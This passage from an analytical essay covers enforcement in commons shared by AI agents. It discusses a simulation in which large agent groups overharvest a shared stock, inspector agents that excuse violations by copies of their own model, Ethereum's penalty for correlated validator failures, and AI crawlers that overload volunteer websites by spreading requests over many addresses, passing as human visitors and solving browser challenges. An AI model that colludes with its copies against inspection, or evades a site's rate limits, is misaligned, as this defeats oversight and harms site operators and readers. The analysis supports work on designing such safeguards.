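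In the commons game, *n* agents shared a stock for 20 rounds. Each round, every agent took either 1/(2*n*) or 1/*n* of the stock. If everyone took the smaller share, the remaining half grew back to the full amount, but if everyone took the larger share, nothing was left to regrow. Agents saw how many others had taken the smaller share in the previous round but not which ones, and they could not talk to or punish each other.

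Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of higher earners. The table shows these populations' results after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from 0% for the worst possible group result to 100% for the best.

| Game | Result, groups of 4 | Result, groups of 64 | Users favouring the group, groups of 4 | Users favouring the group, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
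| Commons | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster, which takes half the group | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |

One possible reason is that, under the rules of the commons game, an agent that overharvests in a large group hardly harms itself. When a single agent takes double from a full stock, the next round's stock is 16% smaller in a group of four but only 0.8% smaller in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues point out that small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperative agents, which then do well enough for others to copy them. If half of all users favour the group, one in 16 groups of four is entirely cooperative, and practically no group of 64 is.

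Groups also failed without selfish instructions. Gemini's strategies for favouring the group did well in groups of four, but groups of 64 made up entirely of these strategies reached only about 50%. Claude's and GPT's did well at every size. A developer who tested Gemini only in small groups would have missed the problem.

The study used small models at low reasoning effort, and the strength of the effect depended on how readily users copied success. It also included no monitoring or penalties, so it is evidence that large anonymous populations need some kind of enforcement, but not that enforcement would work in them. Field evidence on group size among people is more mixed.

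### What the higher levels would handle

Smaller groups would restore some familiarity. If 10,000 agents were split into 200 groups of 50, the same inspector would return to each agent every seven weeks, and each group would have a new case about every two days.

But small groups have little reason to enforce rules if they all draw on one pool. When the damage from overuse falls evenly on 10,000 agents, a group of 50 bears only 0.5% of the damage one of its members causes. A higher level can change this by giving each group its own quota, so that a member who takes too much takes it from the rest of the group. The Philippine irrigation federation did something similar by dividing the water among its nine zanjeras.

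A higher level is also needed for offences that no single group can recognise. If an operator places one agent in each of the 200 groups and each agent takes slightly too much, every group records one minor first offence. Only a body that compares the groups' records will find that the same operator is behind all 200 offences. The same body could hear appeals and, when one group excludes an agent, prevent that agent from joining another.

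It is less clear who would run it. Organisations that have agreed on common rules can set up such a body themselves, but the open internet has no central authority to set one up. Reid and colleagues leave governments to decide whether to step in where voluntary coalitions can't.

### When inspectors share a blind spot

An agent that inspects a copy of itself may make the same mistake as the copy, or may excuse the copy's mistake. If each violation is inspected once, by a randomly assigned inspector, and a fraction *f* of inspectors never report, the detection probability falls from *p* to (1 − *f*)*p*. For example, if *p* is 0.3 and half the inspectors never report, the probability falls to 0.15, and the fine needed to deter a theft worth 5 rises from about 17 to about 33.

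Extra inspections make up for this only if the inspectors fail independently. If silent inspectors are scattered through the population, the next inspector may be one that reports violations. But if all the inspectors are copies that overlook the same half of violations, no number of inspections can raise detection above 50%. In the table, each inspection has a 30% chance of finding a violation that the inspector is able and willing to report.

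| Inspections per violation | All inspectors report | A random half stay silent | All overlook the same half of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 66% | 39% | 33% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% | 49% |

Ten inspectors from one model family may therefore catch fewer violations than five from different families.

A fault in one model could also make thousands of its copies overload a server in the same minute, though none had broken a rule before. Under graduated sanctions based only on each agent's record, every copy would receive a warning.

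### Ethereum's penalty for failing together

The blockchain Ethereum has a rule for failures of this kind. Its ledger depends on validators, programs that vote on which new entries to accept. Each validator's owner deposits at least 32 units of Ethereum's currency, ether (ETH), worth roughly $59,000 in July 2026.

An Ethereum validator that signs two contradictory votes could be helping to falsify the ledger. The two signed messages prove the offence, so only one participant needs to report it. Once the proof is in the ledger, software automatically begins to eject the validator and takes part of its deposit. Ethereum's official *Electra* specification sets this first penalty at 1/4,096 of the deposit, or about 0.008 ETH for a deposit of 32 ETH.

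Another penalty follows 18 days later. eth2book's *Slashing*, a chapter of a technical guide to Ethereum, gives the formula as

min(*B*, 3*SB*/*T*),

where *B* is the validator's own deposit, *T* is the total of all active validators' deposits, and *S* is the total deposited by validators that were caught within 18 days before or after it. The table applies this to a validator with 32 ETH when the total is 40 million ETH, close to the level in mid-2026.

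| Validators caught in the same period | Later penalty for each |
|---|---|
| One | Less than 0.0001 ETH |
| 39 | 0.003 ETH |
| 1% of all deposits | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% of all deposits | 9.6 ETH |
| A third or more of all deposits | 32 ETH, the whole deposit |

The offender also pays penalties for missed votes until it can withdraw its deposit, about 36 days later. eth2book put these penalties at up to 0.08 ETH when Ethereum had 500,000 validators.

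Ostrom's villagers raised the penalty for repeat offenders, whereas Ethereum raises it when many validators offend at once, and ejects each of them for a first offence. But an isolated offence now costs a validator little. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* shows that the initial penalty rose from 0.25 ETH under the original rules to 1 ETH, before falling to its current level. eth2book had argued for removing it, because in practice it mostly punished small owners for setting up their machines badly.

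A penalty for failing together can reach a large owner even if nobody knows which validators it owns. *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives* explains that a large owner's mistakes tend to repeat across everything it controls, even if its money is split among many accounts. On 10 September 2025, for example, a maintenance mistake at the company Ankr led to penalties for 39 validators. According to SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025), Ankr shut down the machines 28 minutes after the penalties began. But as the table shows, 39 validators are far too few for the later penalty to matter, because it becomes severe only when a failure is large enough to threaten the whole ledger.

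That severe end of the scale has had little testing. eth2book reports that the later penalty was always zero while Ethereum was phasing the rule in. The rule also doesn't cover validators that merely stop working. On 4 December 2025, the same fault overloaded nearly all the machines running Prysm, one of several programs that validators' owners can choose. Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems* reports that participation fell as low as 75% and validators missed about 382 ETH in rewards over roughly four and a half hours.

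Other programs kept the ledger running. If the faulty program had been running on more than a third of the network, Ethereum would temporarily have been unable to make new entries final. A fault in a program running on more than two-thirds could make false entries final. Yet Prysm's developers noted afterwards that another program, Lighthouse, might be running on more than 56% of the network, so the threat of heavy penalties evidently had not persuaded enough owners to use a wider mix of programs.

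A comparable rule for AI agents would penalize each offender more when more agents committed the same violation in the same period, which would give operators a reason not to run everything on one model. The rule would work only if operators posted deposits and violations were as easy to prove as two contradictory signatures. It could also be unfair, because a small operator using a popular model would pay heavily for a fault it did not cause. Making the model's developer pay part of the penalty would reduce this unfairness.

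### Who is strong enough to punish

Detection is of little use if the other users can't hurt the offender enough. Suppose a violation gains the offender *g*. User *i* can impose a loss *L*ᵢ on the offender at a cost *k*ᵢ to itself, including any retaliation, and the most it will accept is *a*ᵢ. The group can deter the violation only if

*p* × (the sum of *L*ᵢ over all users for whom *k*ᵢ ≤ *a*ᵢ) > *g*.

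For example, suppose that when one agent in a group of 100 breaks a rule, half of the others would each give up 1 unit to make it lose 3. If the group catches three violations in ten, the expected loss from a violation is about 0.3 × 50 × 3 = 45 units. That easily deters an agent that would gain 5 units from a violation, but would no longer deter it if it grew strong enough to gain 50.

A strong agent can also scare others out of punishing it. If it can retaliate by taking 2 from each punisher, each loses 3 in total, more than the 1 each will accept. Nobody is willing to punish it, so the deterrent falls from 45 to zero.

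An operator with many agents causes the same problem even if each agent is weak. Suppose it runs a share *x* of the *n* agents and each of them gains *g* by breaking the rule. Its agents won't punish one another. If a share *h* of the remaining agents will each pay *a*, and each unit paid costs the operator *r*, the group can deter it only if

*ph*(1 − *x*)*nra* > *xng*.

The number of agents cancels out, which leaves

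*x*/(1 − *x*) < *phra*/*g*.

With the numbers above and a gain of 5 per agent, the limit is 8.3% of the population. An operator with 50 of 1,000 agents would gain 250 and face an expected loss of up to 428. With 100 agents, it would gain 500, but its expected loss would be at most 405. The table shows how the limit changes with detection and willingness.

| Violations detected | Largest share one operator can have, half of the others willing | Largest share, all of the others willing |
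|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.3% | 15% |
| 60% | 15% | 26% |
| 100% | 23% | 38% |

This helps explain why the rough equality of users in Ostrom's cases mattered so much. In a group of 100 equal users, each has 1% of the total, and on these numbers the group could deter any one of them by noticing 3.4% of violations. If one user had 30% and its gain grew in proportion, then even if the others noticed every violation, they could deter it only if more than half of them were willing to punish.

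Counting agents can hide this kind of inequality. *EIP-7251*, a proposal to change Ethereum's rules, says that the network had more than 830,000 validators in October 2023, partly because no validator could count for more than 32 ETH. It says many of these validators were redundant because they had the same owner. If each agent had one vote on penalties, an operator could gain votes by splitting its work among more agents. Votes and quotas should therefore belong to operators, as far as the group can identify them.

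A server that can refuse requests is in a much better position, because refusing takes almost no resources. But it still has to identify whose requests to refuse.

### AI crawlers and open websites

Charities and volunteers who run open websites already face large numbers of users that are often disguised and much better funded than the sites. AI companies collect training material with crawlers, which are programs that download web pages. Most crawlers are simpler than AI agents, but they also draw on a commons, because each request uses server capacity that readers need.

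The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used for downloading images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. Most of the increase came from programs copying its image collection. According to the Foundation's account, republished in The Signpost (2025), network traffic doubled after former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, when many people watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. The Foundation is equipped for such surges, but some of its connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers until engineers rerouted the traffic.

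Crawlers are expensive to serve because they request pages that few people read. Servers close to readers store popular pages, but requests for obscure ones more often go to a main data centre. In *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* (2025), Petrillo and Müller attributed 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic to bots. Sometimes several teams at one large company take the same data without knowing about one another.

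Smaller sites have suffered more. Willis and colleagues mention crawlers that knocked code-hosting sites offline. Drew DeVault, founder of the code-hosting site SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that each week he spent between 20% and 100% of his working time fighting crawlers and the site had dozens of brief outages. The requests came from tens of thousands of addresses, each making so few that it looked like an ordinary visitor.

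An operator with many addresses can get around a simple rate limit. If a site allows each address 1,000 requests an hour, an operator with 10,000 addresses can make 10 million, while a volunteer with one address can make only 1,000. Blocking one address also has little effect on an operator with thousands of others.

Many volunteer projects use challenges, which make a visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before it can see a page. When the GNOME software project tried one called Anubis in 2025, only about 3% of the 81,000 requests it received in two and a half hours got through. But the puzzles also delay honest visitors, especially on old phones, and shut out people whose browsers can't run them. A determined crawler can also solve them cheaply. At two seconds of computing per address, 50,000 addresses would take about 28 hours on one processor core, and renting the core for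 that long costs a dollar or two. In August 2025 Codeberg, another volunteer-run code-hosting site, reported that some crawlers were now solving the puzzles.

Wikimedia has moved towards asking users to identify themselves. When *New global API rate limits* (Tweed, 2026) announced new rules, about a third of requests to Wikimedia's APIs, which programs use to fetch data, came from unidentified sources. Anonymous requests would face low limits from March 2026, applied across all Wikimedia projects combined, and identified users would get higher limits from April. Bots that volunteers have approved on any Wikimedia wiki are exempt.

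This is a form of nested enforcement. Local communities decide which bots to trust, and the Foundation enforces a common limit on the rest. Its weakness is that approval by even the least careful wiki counts everywhere.

The limits may also hinder honest users. Tweed hoped to spare volunteers but warned that a few very active tools might hit the limits, and a notice on Wikimedia Phabricator, where volunteers track software work, contains a request to adapt one tool to them. Tweed made his announcement before the limits took effect, so it isn't evidence of how well they worked.

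Wikimedia also sells high-volume access. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity* describes paid plans that include daily copies of the data, a live stream of changes and technical support. The plans serve large companies better than crawling does, which gives those companies less reason to overload the site. The deals are probably the most promising part of the response, but they work best with companies that are willing to be identified.

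Disguised crawlers are a harder problem. Wikimedia's figures for May and June 2025 at first showed a surge in human readers. After improving its bot detection, Wikimedia found that much of the extra traffic came from bots built to look human, heise online reported that October. Petrillo and Müller add that some crawlers get around rate limits and that anyone can pretend to be a particular company's bot. A penalty based on the name in a request may therefore fall on a company that did nothing wrong.
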